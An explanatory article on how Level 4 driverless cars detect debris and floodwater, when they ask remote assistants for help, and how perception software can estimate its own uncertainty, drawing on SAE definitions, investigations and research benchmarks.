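# How driverless cars detect trouble and ask for help in unusual road conditions

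## What a driverless car should do when it meets something it cannot handle

A driverless car's hardware and software do all of the driving, and nobody on board has to be ready to take over. Waymo and other companies run fleets of these cars as taxis in American cities. When the software cannot work out how to go on, the car can contact a person in a distant office for help over a mobile network. The cars handle most situations, but some have driven over debris, into floodwater (as in San Antonio) or into lanes that road crews had closed. Each such event raises the question of whether the car failed to detect the danger or failed to ask for help.

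A car that did not detect the danger needs better sensors or better training data, while a car that detected it and carried on needs different rules for slowing, stopping and asking for help. Telling the two apart first requires knowing what the car was supposed to do. Most of the vocabulary for describing that comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016, from SAE International, the professional body of automotive engineers.

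### What Level 4 promises

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. That task consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but does not include choosing the destination.

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives or constantly supervises the system. At Level 3, the automated driving system (ADS) drives, but a person must stay ready to step in. When the ADS reaches a limit, it issues a "request to intervene" and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person takes over. At Level 4, nobody has to stand ready, so the ADS must perform the fallback itself. After a malfunction, or when the car leaves the conditions the ADS was designed for,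 the ADS must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Level 5 works the same way but is not restricted to particular conditions. The newest edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) describes Level 4 more plainly as automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk".

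A minimal risk condition can be a stop in the middle of the lane as well as on the hard shoulder, depending on what has failed and where. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal accident investigator, notes that Waymo itself refers to its fifth-generation system as Level 4. A level describes the role that a system's designers intend for it, including who is meant to handle a failure, but it is not evidence that the system handles failures well. SAE International now states outright that its taxonomy of levels is not a safety standard.

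The "defined conditions" of Level 4 are the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other circumstances for which its makers designed the system. SAE International's 2021 text gives the example of a vehicle that operates only on a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Most limits are harder to identify. Rain may set in or dirt may cover the lane lines, and temporary changes like these do not necessarily put the car outside its domain. The ADS has to determine continually whether a change has become serious enough to call for the fallback, so keeping the car within even its formal limits depends on the system recognizing when it has reached them.

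A car can also meet a strange object well inside its domain, on a dry street at noon, with every sensor and computer working as designed. In that case, neither of the two triggers for the fallback, a malfunction or an exit from the domain, has clearly occurred. Engineers call a rare situation that the system's design or training did not adequately cover an edge case, and the companies employ remote humans largely to help with these.

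### Remote assistance and remote driving

A remote human can either assist a driverless vehicle or drive it. SAE International defines remote assistance as giving the vehicle information or advice when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, while the ADS continues to do all of the driving. The person might plot a new path around unannounced roadworks, which the car then follows by itself. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and has the authority to overrule the ADS. The vocabulary from BSI (2023), the British national standards body, defines remote assistance more narrowly, excluding any immediate safety-critical intervention.

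An interviewer in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) said the terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving" seemed "a bit over the horizon". *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 inquiry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found from the written answers of seven American companies that all seven now rely on remote workers, who generally advise the car and do not steer it. Tesla is an exception, and said its operators can take control and drive the car at up to 10 mph. The distinction between advising and driving is also starting to matter in law. On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed a law that will regulate where remote drivers may work and how they must be licensed from July 2028, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

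The vehicle safety specialist Philip Koopman disputes the SAE distinction between remote driving and remote assistance. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), he argues that any remote assistance that involves vehicle motion should probably count as driving. He cites a case in San Francisco in which a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green, and the car entered the junction and was involved in a mishap with a crossing vehicle. He asks what the assistant was doing, if not driving. His objection is hard to answer when assigning blame, but the distinction is still useful for finding out which part of the system failed. If a remote assistant rather than a remote driver made the mistake, the ADS must also have accepted the bad advice, so there are two failures to look for instead of one.

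### Six steps and their failures

Between the first sight of a hazard and the paperwork afterwards, a Level 4 car and its operator have to get through six steps.

1. The car perceives the hazard. If the system does not represent the danger at all, or takes it for something harmless, the failure is a missed detection.
2. The system recognises that the hazard may exceed its competence. A failure here has no name of its own, because it shows only in what the car does next.
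3. The system continues, slows, stops or sends a help request, which is a message asking a remote human for information or guidance. An unsafe response to a danger that the system did detect is a misjudged hazard. If the system had grounds to ask and did not, or asked too late, the failure is a missed request.
4. A remote human replies, and the system checks the reply before acting on it. The failure is a wrong answer.
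5. If no usable reply comes, the car reaches a minimal risk condition. Should the stop itself create a new danger, it is an unsafe stop.
6. The company reports the event. This step fails when nobody can tell from the report which of the earlier steps went wrong.

A car does not have to go through all six steps. It handles most hazards at the third, for example by steering round a parked van, without alerting a human.

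### A ladder in the lane

Suppose an aluminium ladder has fallen off a van and lies across the right-hand lane of a city street. It is noon and the road is dry. An empty Level 4 taxi approaches at 35 mph, or about 16 metres a second. The street, speed and weather are all within its operational design domain.

The car first has to detect the ladder, which is difficult because the rails and rungs are thin, they rise only a few centimetres above the asphalt, and the road surface shows through the gaps. The system may register nothing, or it may label the pattern as road markings. Both are missed detections, and in either case the taxi runs over the ladder at full speed, perhaps bursting a tyre or wedging the ladder under its floor.

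If the system instead registers the ladder as a long, low object that fits none of the categories it learned in training, it has to treat the poor fit as a warning. The object is 60 metres ahead, and the car will reach it in just under four seconds. SAE International illustrates remote assistance with a less dangerous case, in which a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. That car errs on the side of caution. The dangerous error with the ladder is to settle on the system's best guess, a flattened cardboard box, and discard the uncertainty that should have slowed the car. By the definitions above, this is also a missed detection, even though the sensors picked up the object.

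If the car is still unsure, it must slow or stop first and then ask for help. At 35 mph, moderate braking can stop it in about 40 metres, before any remote human could help. Koopman thinks the often-quoted response time of ten seconds suits only a driver who is mentally ready to step in on a quiet road, and that someone confronted with a confusing scene may need 45 seconds or a minute. Even in ten seconds, the taxi would travel more than 150 metres at that speed. Deciding to straddle the ladder, or swerving into a lane where a cyclist is riding, would be a misjudged hazard at this point. It would be a missed request if the car recorded low confidence in its own label but drove on without contacting anyone, or contacted someone only when its front wheels were already on the rungs.

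A driverless taxi might stop in good time for a ladder in the road and send its camera images to a remote assistant, asking whether it may drive over the object. Viewing the ladder on a screen, in flat light, the assistant could mistake it for strips of road sealant and answer yes. This wrong answer does harm only if the system accepts it. All seven companies assured the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's staff doubt this because a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent wrongly answered its question about the bus's signals. There is also a more general reason for doubt. A car asks for help because its own reading of the scene is weak, and it may have only that reading to check the answer against. It can still brake for a pedestrian who steps out, but it may have no good basis for overruling a human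 about the ladder.

The connection may also drop, so that no reply comes. Several companies told the senator's staff that their cars then head for a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over to the side of the road. The staff point out that this plan assumes the car can pull over without advice. A car that has just asked for advice cannot always do that. Staying put behind the ladder would also meet the SAE definition, but it is unsafe if the taxi is just beyond a blind bend. Pulling over is unsafe if the car has already run onto the ladder and drags it across the lane on the way to the kerb. A Cruise robotaxi made a far worse error of this kind in 2023. It had struck a pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, and it dragged her during a movement that its designers had meant to make the scene safer. Koopman notes that the car did not wait for remote help before it moved.

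The entry "Vehicle struck object in roadway" in an incident report would be true, but it would not show whether the cause was a missed detection, a misjudged hazard, a missed request for help or a wrong answer.

### Not knowing when to ask

Koopman writes that one way to look at many robotaxi incidents is that the car "did not detect that it was time to ask" a human for help, a failure near the start of this sequence. He attributes this to a known weakness of machine learning, the technique by which these systems learn to recognise objects from large numbers of examples. Such a system tends to be overconfident when it meets something unlike its examples and does not register the difference. It might miss a pedestrian because of an unusual clothing colour, and have no indication that it had missed anyone. He also mentions that cars from two companies have driven into freshly poured concrete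 because the construction markings around it did not resemble the training data closely enough.

The claim is plausible, but Koopman supports it with cases and an argument about mechanism, and gives no count. Outsiders cannot currently supply one. Every company that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey approached refused to disclose how often its remote staff step in. Even that figure would cover only the requests that cars made, while Koopman is concerned about the requests they should have made but did not.

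If Koopman is right, failing to detect trouble and failing to ask for help are often the same event. A car cannot ask about a ladder that its software has not detected or has confidently labelled as cardboard. Koopman's phrase covers these cases, whereas the term "missed request" applies only where the system had some grounds for asking.

A car that fails to identify the ladder can still register that its identification is poor, and then slow down, stop and ask for help. In that case nobody is harmed, even though the car's perception was inadequate. An investigator who wants to know whether the car had this second chance must check its records. If they contain no trace of the ladder, the car had nothing to ask about. If they show the ladder with a low confidence score and no message sent, the car had grounds to ask for help but did not ask.

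## How sensors detect debris and water on the road

A car's sensors can record a ladder only if enough light or radio energy returns to them from it. Driverless cars commonly combine three kinds of sensor. Cameras capture colour and texture in fine detail but do not measure distance directly. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, each of which becomes one point in a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings called a point cloud. Radar does the same with radio waves, and also measures how fast an object is approaching from the change in the echo's frequency, known as the Doppler shift. Low objects and standing water cause problems for all three, partly because of physics and partly because of how the software filters the echoes.

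### A 15-centimetre block at stopping distance

Suppose a car is travelling at 45 mph (20.1 metres a second) towards a concrete block 15 cm high. The sensors, software and brakes need 0.3 seconds to react, and the car then slows at 4 m/s², which is firm braking but not an emergency stop. It covers about 6 m before it begins to slow (20.1 × 0.3) and about 51 m while braking (20.1² ÷ 8), so it needs about 57 m to stop. These values and the lidar spacing below are illustrative and do not describe any company's car.

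Lidar beams spread apart with distance. If neighbouring beams are 0.1° apart vertically, the gap between them at 57 m is 57 × tan 0.1°, or about 10 cm, so one or two beams hit the block. If the horizontal spacing is the same and the block is 15 cm wide, the lidar gets between one and four points from it in total. The thin rails of a fallen ladder can lie between two beams and return nothing.

This calculation assumes that every beam that hits the block produces an echo strong enough to register. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) makes the same assumption in working out the geometric conditions under which a lidar will detect an obstacle. Dark objects, however, can reflect too little light to register. Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) used a 64-beam lidar to record *FRED*, a dataset from flooded Australian roads. It detects a target that reflects 10% of the light with better than 90%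 reliability, but only out to 45 m. A strip of black tyre is about that dark, and the car in the example needs to detect it from farther away. The lidar's beams are also 0.7° apart, which leaves gaps of about 70 cm at 57 m, so most of the time no beam would hit the block.

The number of lidar beams matters much less at close range. In the simulations of *Can you see me now?* (2024), lidars with 32, 64 and 128 beams detected nearby obstacles about equally well, but the 32-beam lidar's performance fell rapidly with distance.

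A camera captures more detail, but not much more. The one on Malone's car divides a vertical view of 31.9° into 1,200 rows of pixels. At 57 m, the block would be about six pixels high and cover fewer than 40 of the image's 2.3 million pixels. Most of the litter in *RoLID-11K* (2026), a set of over 11,000 dashcam images of roadside rubbish, covers roughly 250 to 630 pixels, and even then the paper treats the litter's small size as the main difficulty.

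The car can wait for a better view, but at ten lidar scans a second it moves 2 m between scans, so waiting for five more would bring it 10 m closer to the block. Harder braking would recover some of that distance. At 1 g, close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road, the car could stop in about 27 m including the delay, and at that range three or four beams would hit the block. On a wet road it could not brake that hard, and even on a dry one a driver close behind might not stop in time.

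### Why radar software discards stationary objects

Radar works in darkness and rain, but its echoes from a solid object in the lane weaken quickly with distance. Their strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object twice as far away returns an echo one-sixteenth as strong. *RTNH+* (2023), a paper on object detection with radar, points out that the thresholds used to remove noise from radar data can therefore remove distant objects too.

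Conventional car radar cannot usefully measure height, according to *4D Millimeter-Wave Radar in Autonomous Driving* (2023). A bridge over the road, a metal plate set into it and a block lying on it can all appear as an echo from straight ahead. Speed does not distinguish them either, because every fixed object appears to approach a moving car at the car's own speed multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the object and the direction of travel. Software can pick out moving vehicles because they don't fit this rule, but a block fits it just as the road surface and the bridge do.

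Engineers often discard stationary radar echoes. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021) leaves them out of its analysis because, where no object is present, a spurious echo can't be distinguished from a reflection off the ground. *SAFERad* (2025) considers filtering out weak echoes because they are less likely to come from real objects. Both filters reduce false alarms, but they also remove the kind of echo that a small block, a plank or a piece of tyre would produce.

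Some cars on sale today have a similar restriction. In 2024, two Fords using hands-free driver assistance hit stationary cars on American highways, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains that above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told investigators that it wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs, overpasses and bridge supports. In one of the crashes, the system detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, probably by radar alone, and its confidence was too low to trigger emergency braking.

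Ford could make that choice because a human driver was supposed to be watching the road. A driverless car has no driver to notice what the filter removes, so it needs another way to check a stationary echo. It can compare the echo with lidar points and camera images from the same spot. Newer radars also help because they measure height. *Road Boundary Detection Using 4D mmWave Radar for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses that measurement to distinguish structures a car can pass beneath from barriers it must avoid. This is harder for a low object, because the block is only 15 cm higher than the road.

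### A plastic bag or a concrete block

A car must also work out what it has detected. A crumpled plastic bag and a lump of concrete of the same size can return the same three lidar points, and at six pixels across they can look alike in a camera image. Radar could in principle separate them, because concrete reflects more radio energy than thin plastic does, but the filters may already have removed the concrete's weak, stationary echo. The bag may flutter, which would distinguish it after a few more scans, if the car is far enough away to wait for them.

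The car therefore has to act on the probability, p, that the object is solid. Ignoring the option of steering round it, braking hard is worthwhile on average when p × (the harm of hitting a block) is greater than (1 − p) × (the harm of braking for a bag). If we assume, for illustration, that hitting a block is 20 times as bad as braking for a bag, the break-even value of p is 1/21, or just under 5%. The car should then brake even for an object that is 90% likely to be a bag. The threshold is higher when a lorry is close behind, because needless braking is more dangerous.

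Both kinds of error happen on real roads. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) cites AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures showing that debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) gives an example of the opposite error, describing test recordings of a driver-assistance system in which overhead structures set off two of ten automatic braking events.

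A car that detects an object 100 m away can slow down, collect more scans and still stop gently if the object turns out to be concrete. If it first detects the object at 30 m, it can only brake hard, swerve or drive over it.

### What comes back from standing water

Dry asphalt is rough enough to scatter a laser pulse in every direction, including back towards the car, but calm water behaves more like a mirror. A beam from a lidar mounted 2 m above the ground meets the road 57 m ahead at an angle of only about 2°, and water reflects most of the light away from the car at that angle. If the light that returns is weaker than the sensor's background noise, the lidar records no point. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) models this effect and finds that wet roads are the main cause of missing road points in its bad-weather recordings.

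Malone and colleagues note that lidars often fail to return points reliably across most of the water on a flooded stretch. The stretch therefore often appears as a hole in the point cloud. The hole is an ambiguous clue, because a very dark surface or one beyond the lidar's range also leaves a gap.

Sometimes a pulse deflected by the water hits a wall or a parked car and returns by the same path. The lidar calculates positions as if the light had traveled in a straight line, so it places the object below the road surface, like a reflection in a pond. *All Weather Perception* (2016) reports this effect on wet roads, where stray points led the software to estimate that the ground was lower than it was.

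Water is hard for cameras to detect because it has no fixed appearance. It may be brown with mud or reflect the colours of the sky and buildings, while image-recognition software works best on things with a consistent colour, shape and texture. Radar adds little, since calm water reflects most of the radio energy away from the car, and smooth dry asphalt largely does the same.

In a filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that one of its cars had detected potentially untraversable floodwater and driven on at reduced speed. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) is therefore too sweeping, for at least this fleet, when it concludes that the perception systems of current autonomous vehicles are "largely blind to standing water". Its further claim that these systems cannot estimate the water's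 depth is harder to dismiss.

### Why detecting water does not reveal its depth

A driverless car's sensors register at best the surface of water on the road, so the car has to infer the depth from other information. Muddy water looks the same from above whether it is five or fifty centimetres deep, but the car can cross five centimetres and may float or stall in fifty.

One way to estimate the depth of water on a road is to look at objects of known size standing in it. *Knowledge-Guided Floodwater Level Reasoning for Cloud-Edge Collaborative Monitoring* (2026) describes methods that locate vehicles and pedestrians in an image and estimate the depth where they stand, in one case by comparing the waterline with the position of a person's joints. If water reaches the hub of a parked car's wheel, for instance, it is roughly 30 cm deep at that wheel. Similarly, if a 15 cm kerb has disappeared,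 the water beside it must be at least 15 cm deep. These estimates hold only for one spot, and the lane may dip a few metres further on. Seeing another vehicle get through also helps, but a lorry can cross water that would stop a taxi.

A more general method uses a detailed map of the dry road. Still water has a level surface, so the edge of the flood shows how high the water stands. If the road at the water's edge is 40 cm higher than the bottom of the dip, the water is about 40 cm deep at its deepest point. The calculation fails if the water is flowing down a slope or has washed away the road surface, and the car must also know its position precisely. Malone and colleagues returned to their sites months after the floods and recorded them dry, partly so that other researchers could develop map-based methods.

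They also found that flooding makes it harder to recognise a place from camera images. Eight recognition methods matched every dry-road image to the correct location, but in the flooded recordings their success rates fell by between 5 and 18 percentage points on average. Precise satellite positioning, which the research car had, can make up for this where the signal is good.

Operators can use rainfall data and flood warnings to decide which roads to avoid before a car gets there, although these sources do not measure the water's depth at a particular spot. Waymo's first response to its flooding problem relied on weather-related controls and changes to its maps. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not protect a car from flooding unrelated to the weather, such as from a burst water main.

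Software that estimates water depth directly from images is still some way from use on the road. The model in *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* works on single photographs and needs more computing hardware than cars typically carry. *Knowledge-Guided Floodwater Level Reasoning for Cloud-Edge Collaborative Monitoring* notes that models trained on labelled flood images tend to memorise them and do less well on unfamiliar roads.

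### Recent tests on debris and floods

Researchers have tested how well software detects unexpected objects on the road mainly with camera images. Lost and Found, a dataset published in 2016, contains images of small obstacles that its makers placed on streets. Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan later extended the test to a wider range of unfamiliar objects. In these tests, software has to mark the pixels that belong to something it was not trained to recognise.

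Researchers commonly use two scores. Average precision summarises the share of marked pixels that belong to an unknown object, across all possible alarm thresholds. A perfect score is 100. The false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the share of ordinary pixels that the software wrongly marks when its threshold is set just low enough to catch 95% of the pixels on unknown objects.

Camera software has improved greatly on these scores. A method from 2022 reached an average precision of 49.1 on SegmentMeIfYouCan's general anomaly test, with an FPR95 of 40.8%. *LARAD* (2026), which also uses the layout of the scene to judge whether an object belongs there, reports 96.6 and 2.5%. The same software scores only 77.8 on the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, where a rival method reaches 93.6, so a high score on one set of images does not guarantee a high score on another.

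False-alarm rates are lower still for obstacles on the road surface. *OoDDINO* (2025), which first looks for whole suspicious objects and then refines the result pixel by pixel, cut the FPR95 of an earlier method called RbA from 0.5% to 0.05%. If the road fills a third of a 2.3-megapixel image, a 0.05% rate still means about 380 falsely flagged pixels, some ten times the area of the distant block. These scores are based on pixel counts, so they do not give a detection range in metres.

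Lidar results are far worse. Nekrasov and colleagues used a 128-beam lidar to record 70 sequences of unexpected objects on roads, 68 of them staged. They chose objects that did not appear in the training data, such as a chair and a computer monitor, and adapted five detection methods to find them. Some objects were visible from as far as 150 m, but they scored the methods only on objects within 50 m that returned at least five lidar points.

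Even under these conditions, the best average precision was 5.2 out of 100. RbA scored 0.8, compared with 90.9 on the SegmentMeIfYouCan images. The lowest FPR95 was 58%. An object counted as found only if the software's outline matched it closely enough. The method that found the most objects found 26% of them, and the published scores imply that it produced about 90 false objects for each correct one. The method with the fewest false alarms found 17% and produced about 12 false objects for each correct one.

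Nekrasov and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the software's overconfidence. In one example, it labelled a chair on the road as a vehicle with high confidence. A car would probably still brake for an object labelled as a vehicle, but it would not brake for a ladder labelled as road markings.

Tests on floods are rarer. Malone and colleagues drove a research car as close to the water as was safe at five sites around Brisbane and collected about 5,340 samples. They compared the water that software marked in the camera image with the real water, and divided the area where the two overlapped by the total area they covered. A perfect match scores 100%, and both missed water and false alarms lower the score. They trained one model on a site with large puddles, where it scored 87%. At the other four sites, most of them badly flooded, it scored between 7% and 31%. No method they tested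 scored above 43% at those four sites.

The same model missed most of the water on one road at a distance described as moderate, and marked it fairly well only close up, when a car might no longer have room to stop. It also marked shadows and uneven patches of dry road as water, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. A model trained on a single site is a poor proxy for a commercial system, but its sharp drop in performance elsewhere suggests that training on puddles prepares a model poorly for detecting floods.

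### What benchmark scores cannot show about a fleet

The block in the stopping example would not have counted in the lidar test because it is 57 m away, beyond the 50 m limit, and has at most four lidar points, fewer than the required five. These rules are reasonable for comparing methods, but they exclude the distance at which a car at 45 mph would need to start braking.

According to *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026), the standard camera benchmarks score only pixels on the road and pavement. Software can therefore raise constant false alarms over hedges and shopfronts without lowering its score. In a moving car, another part of the system would have to reject those alarms.

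The scores also do not convert into rates per mile or per hour. A lidar making ten scans a second produces 36,000 scans an hour. One false alarm per thousand scans would be a good result in a test, but on the road it would mean 36 false alarms an hour unless the software checked each one against later scans. Real systems do track objects over time, so their rate should be lower, but scores based on single scans do not measure how much lower.

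Small samples also limit what these tests can show. Nekrasov and colleagues reserved 51 sequences for their final test. Even if a system detected the object in every sequence, and the objects were a fair sample of what falls onto real streets, the system could still miss up to almost 6% of such objects, at the usual 95% confidence level. The sample is probably not fair, because the objects were staged on a handful of quiet roads.

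Commercial fleets may perform much better than the research software, because the companies combine several sensors and train on far more data, most of it private. Outsiders cannot confirm this from public benchmarks. To measure a fleet's performance, they would need to know how many hazards its cars passed, how far away each car was when it first detected them, and how often the cars braked when there was no hazard. The cars' detection logs don't include hazards that the software missed, so someone would have to find those in the raw camera or lidar recordings to get a full count.

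## How the software can tell that it may be wrong

The software can mislabel a ladder as cardboard even when a camera or lidar picks it up clearly. To slow down or ask for help, the car then needs a separate sign that the label may be wrong. That sign can come from the neural network's confidence, disagreement between networks or sensors, or how much the scene differs from the training data. These methods all catch some unfamiliar objects, but dangerous ones are so rare that almost all alarms from even a good detector are false.

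### Why a network can be confident about an unfamiliar object

A neural network that classifies objects computes a score, z, for each category it learned in training. A formula called softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1, which engineers read as probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the categories are cardboard box, road marking and vehicle, and the ladder's scores are 6, 2 and 1. The probability of a box is then e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + e² + e¹), or 97.6%. Softmax compares the categories only with each other, and none of them stands for "something else", so a ladder that looks little like a box can still get this result if it looks even less like a road marking or a vehicle.

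*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a network's arithmetic can also make it overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. Such a network divides all possible inputs into regions, and within each region its scores follow a linear formula, z = Vx + a, where V and a are fixed. An input that moves steadily away from the training data eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gap between the two highest scores generally grows in proportion to the distance, so confidence rises as the input becomes less familiar. A gap of 4 makes the leading category about 55 times as probable as its rival, and a gap of 8 makes it about 3,000 times as probable.

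The proof applies only loosely to the ladder. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that real inputs have limits, so confidence cannot grow forever. A photograph of a ladder on asphalt also differs from one of an empty road in relatively few pixels. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes an extra category that dominates the others far from the training data. This solves the problem in the proof but does not guarantee anything about one odd object on an otherwise ordinary street.

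### Noise in the scene and ignorance in the model

Low confidence can have two causes, which call for different responses. One is a lack of information in the image. An object six pixels high may be a bag or a concrete block, and if the image has too little detail to tell which, more training will not help. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the scene. A closer view reduces it, so the car should slow down and keep looking.

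A ladder in plain view 10 m away may be just as hard to label because the training data contained no ladders. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's training. Having the same software look again is unlikely to help, but a human who recognises the ladder can. A single softmax probability does not show which of the two kinds of uncertainty is present.

### Whether a confidence score can be trusted

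A network is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. To check this, engineers sort its test predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers, and then they average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

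Here nᵢ is the number of predictions in bin i, and N is the total. Suppose a network's predictions fall into two bins. The first has 800 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, and 90% of them are right. The second has 200 with an average confidence of 60%, and 50% are right. The network's ECE is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 6 percentage points.

Engineers can often reduce this error by dividing every score by a constant that they choose on separate data. If the constant is 2, the network's probability that the ladder is a box falls from 97.6% to 82%, but box is still by far the most probable label.

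A network can also have a low ECE and still be overconfident about rare objects. If 10 of 100,000 test objects are ladders, and the network labels all ten as boxes with 98% confidence, these errors add at most 0.01 percentage points to the ECE.

### Disagreement between networks

Another method is to train several networks for the same task, starting each from different random values, and to compare their answers. This makes it possible to separate noise from ignorance, using a quantity called entropy that measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability:

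H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is 0 bits when one category has all the probability, and 1 bit when two categories have half each. For M networks whose average prediction is p̄, the total splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

H(p̄) is the predictive entropy, the uncertainty of the group of networks as a whole. The average of the networks' separate entropies is the expected entropy, which reflects noise in the scene. Subtracting the expected entropy from the predictive entropy gives the mutual information, I, which is large only when the networks disagree and so reflects gaps in what they have learned.

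If two networks both give a 50% chance to a box and 50% to a road marking, the predictive entropy and the expected entropy are both 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. If one network is 99% confident of a box and the other is 99% confident of a road marking, their average is still 50% each, so the predictive entropy is still 1 bit. But the expected entropy is 0.08 bits, which makes the mutual information 0.92 bits. A car could slow down for a closer look in the first case and ask a human in the second.

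If both networks are 99% confident that the ladder is a box, the mutual information is zero. This can easily happen because the networks learned from the same examples. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computing as running one.

### Distance from the training data

Before a network labels an image, it converts the image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Images with similar content tend to have similar vectors, so a monitor can raise an alarm when a new vector lies too far from those of the training images. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, compared several ways of measuring this. The cheapest takes the average training vector, f̄, and calculates the cosine of the angle between it and the new vector, f:

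similarity = (f · f̄) / (‖f‖ ‖f̄‖)

A value near 1 means that the two point in almost the same direction. A single average is crude, however, because motorways and shopping streets may form separate clusters. A Gaussian mixture describes the training data as K overlapping clusters and estimates how common vectors like f are:

p(f) = Σₖ πₖ N(f; μₖ, Cₖ)

N is the bell-shaped normal distribution, πₖ is the share of the data in cluster k, μₖ is the cluster's centre and Cₖ describes its spread. The monitor raises an alarm when p(f) falls below a threshold. A normalizing flow is a more flexible method. It learns a reversible transformation that turns the training vectors into one bell-shaped cluster, where the density is easy to calculate.

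Keser and colleagues tested these methods on recorded images, including the small road hazards in the Lost and Found dataset. They set each method's threshold so that 5% of ordinary street images caused a false alarm. The entropy of a conventional network's output missed 88% of the hazard images. With features from Grounding DINO, a large pretrained model, similarity to the average vector missed 52% and a normalizing flow missed 16%.

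That is a large improvement, but a detector can also score well for the wrong reason. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that separated images of damaged roads from images of clean ones almost perfectly. The two sets of images came from different cameras and places, and the researchers concluded that the detector had mainly learned to recognize those differences. Keser and colleagues also took their ordinary and unusual images from different collections, although they chose Lost and Found for the unusual images because its conditions match those of the ordinary ones.

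Software can label an unfamiliar image correctly. Keser and colleagues ran software trained on European streets on images from India, and its score for labelling pixels rose from 43.6 to 49.4 out of 100 when they kept only the quarter of images most similar to the training data. Distance from the training data therefore tracks errors to some extent, but gaining about six points required rejecting three quarters of the images, which a car cannot do on the road.

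### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of possible labels and, under one assumption, guarantees how often the set will contain the correct label. Engineers start with n labelled examples held out of training. They score each by how badly the network did, for instance 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label. They choose a tolerable error rate, α, sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off, q. For a new object, the set includes every label that scores no more than q.

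With 999 examples and an α of 5%, q is the 950th score. If q is 0.9, every label with a probability of at least 10% enters the set. An object with probabilities of 60% for a box and 35% for a road marking gets both labels, and the car can treat a set of two as a warning. The guarantee is:

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

The assumption is that the new example and the old ones are exchangeable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this to mean that reordering them would not change their joint probability. In practice, the new scene has to come from the same mix of scenes as the old ones. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that violations are "all too common" and can make the sets misleading. Even a change in how the car drives can violate the assumption, since other road users may react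 differently to it.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that the guarantees "collapse" once the environment changes, and give the example of a self-driving car among pedestrians and other drivers. In simulation, they tested a more cautious version of the method that allows for some mismatch. The method in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) also allows for change, provided that engineers can set a limit on its size in advance, which seems hard to do for objects nobody has thought of.

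The guarantee also holds only on average. An α of 5% permits 5,000 errors in 100,000 scenes, so the method could fail on every ladder and still meet the guarantee. If the software assigns a 97.6% probability to "box", the ladder's set would contain only "box", which gives no warning. No set could contain the correct answer, because "ladder" is not one of the categories.

### Checking against other sensors, the map and expected motion

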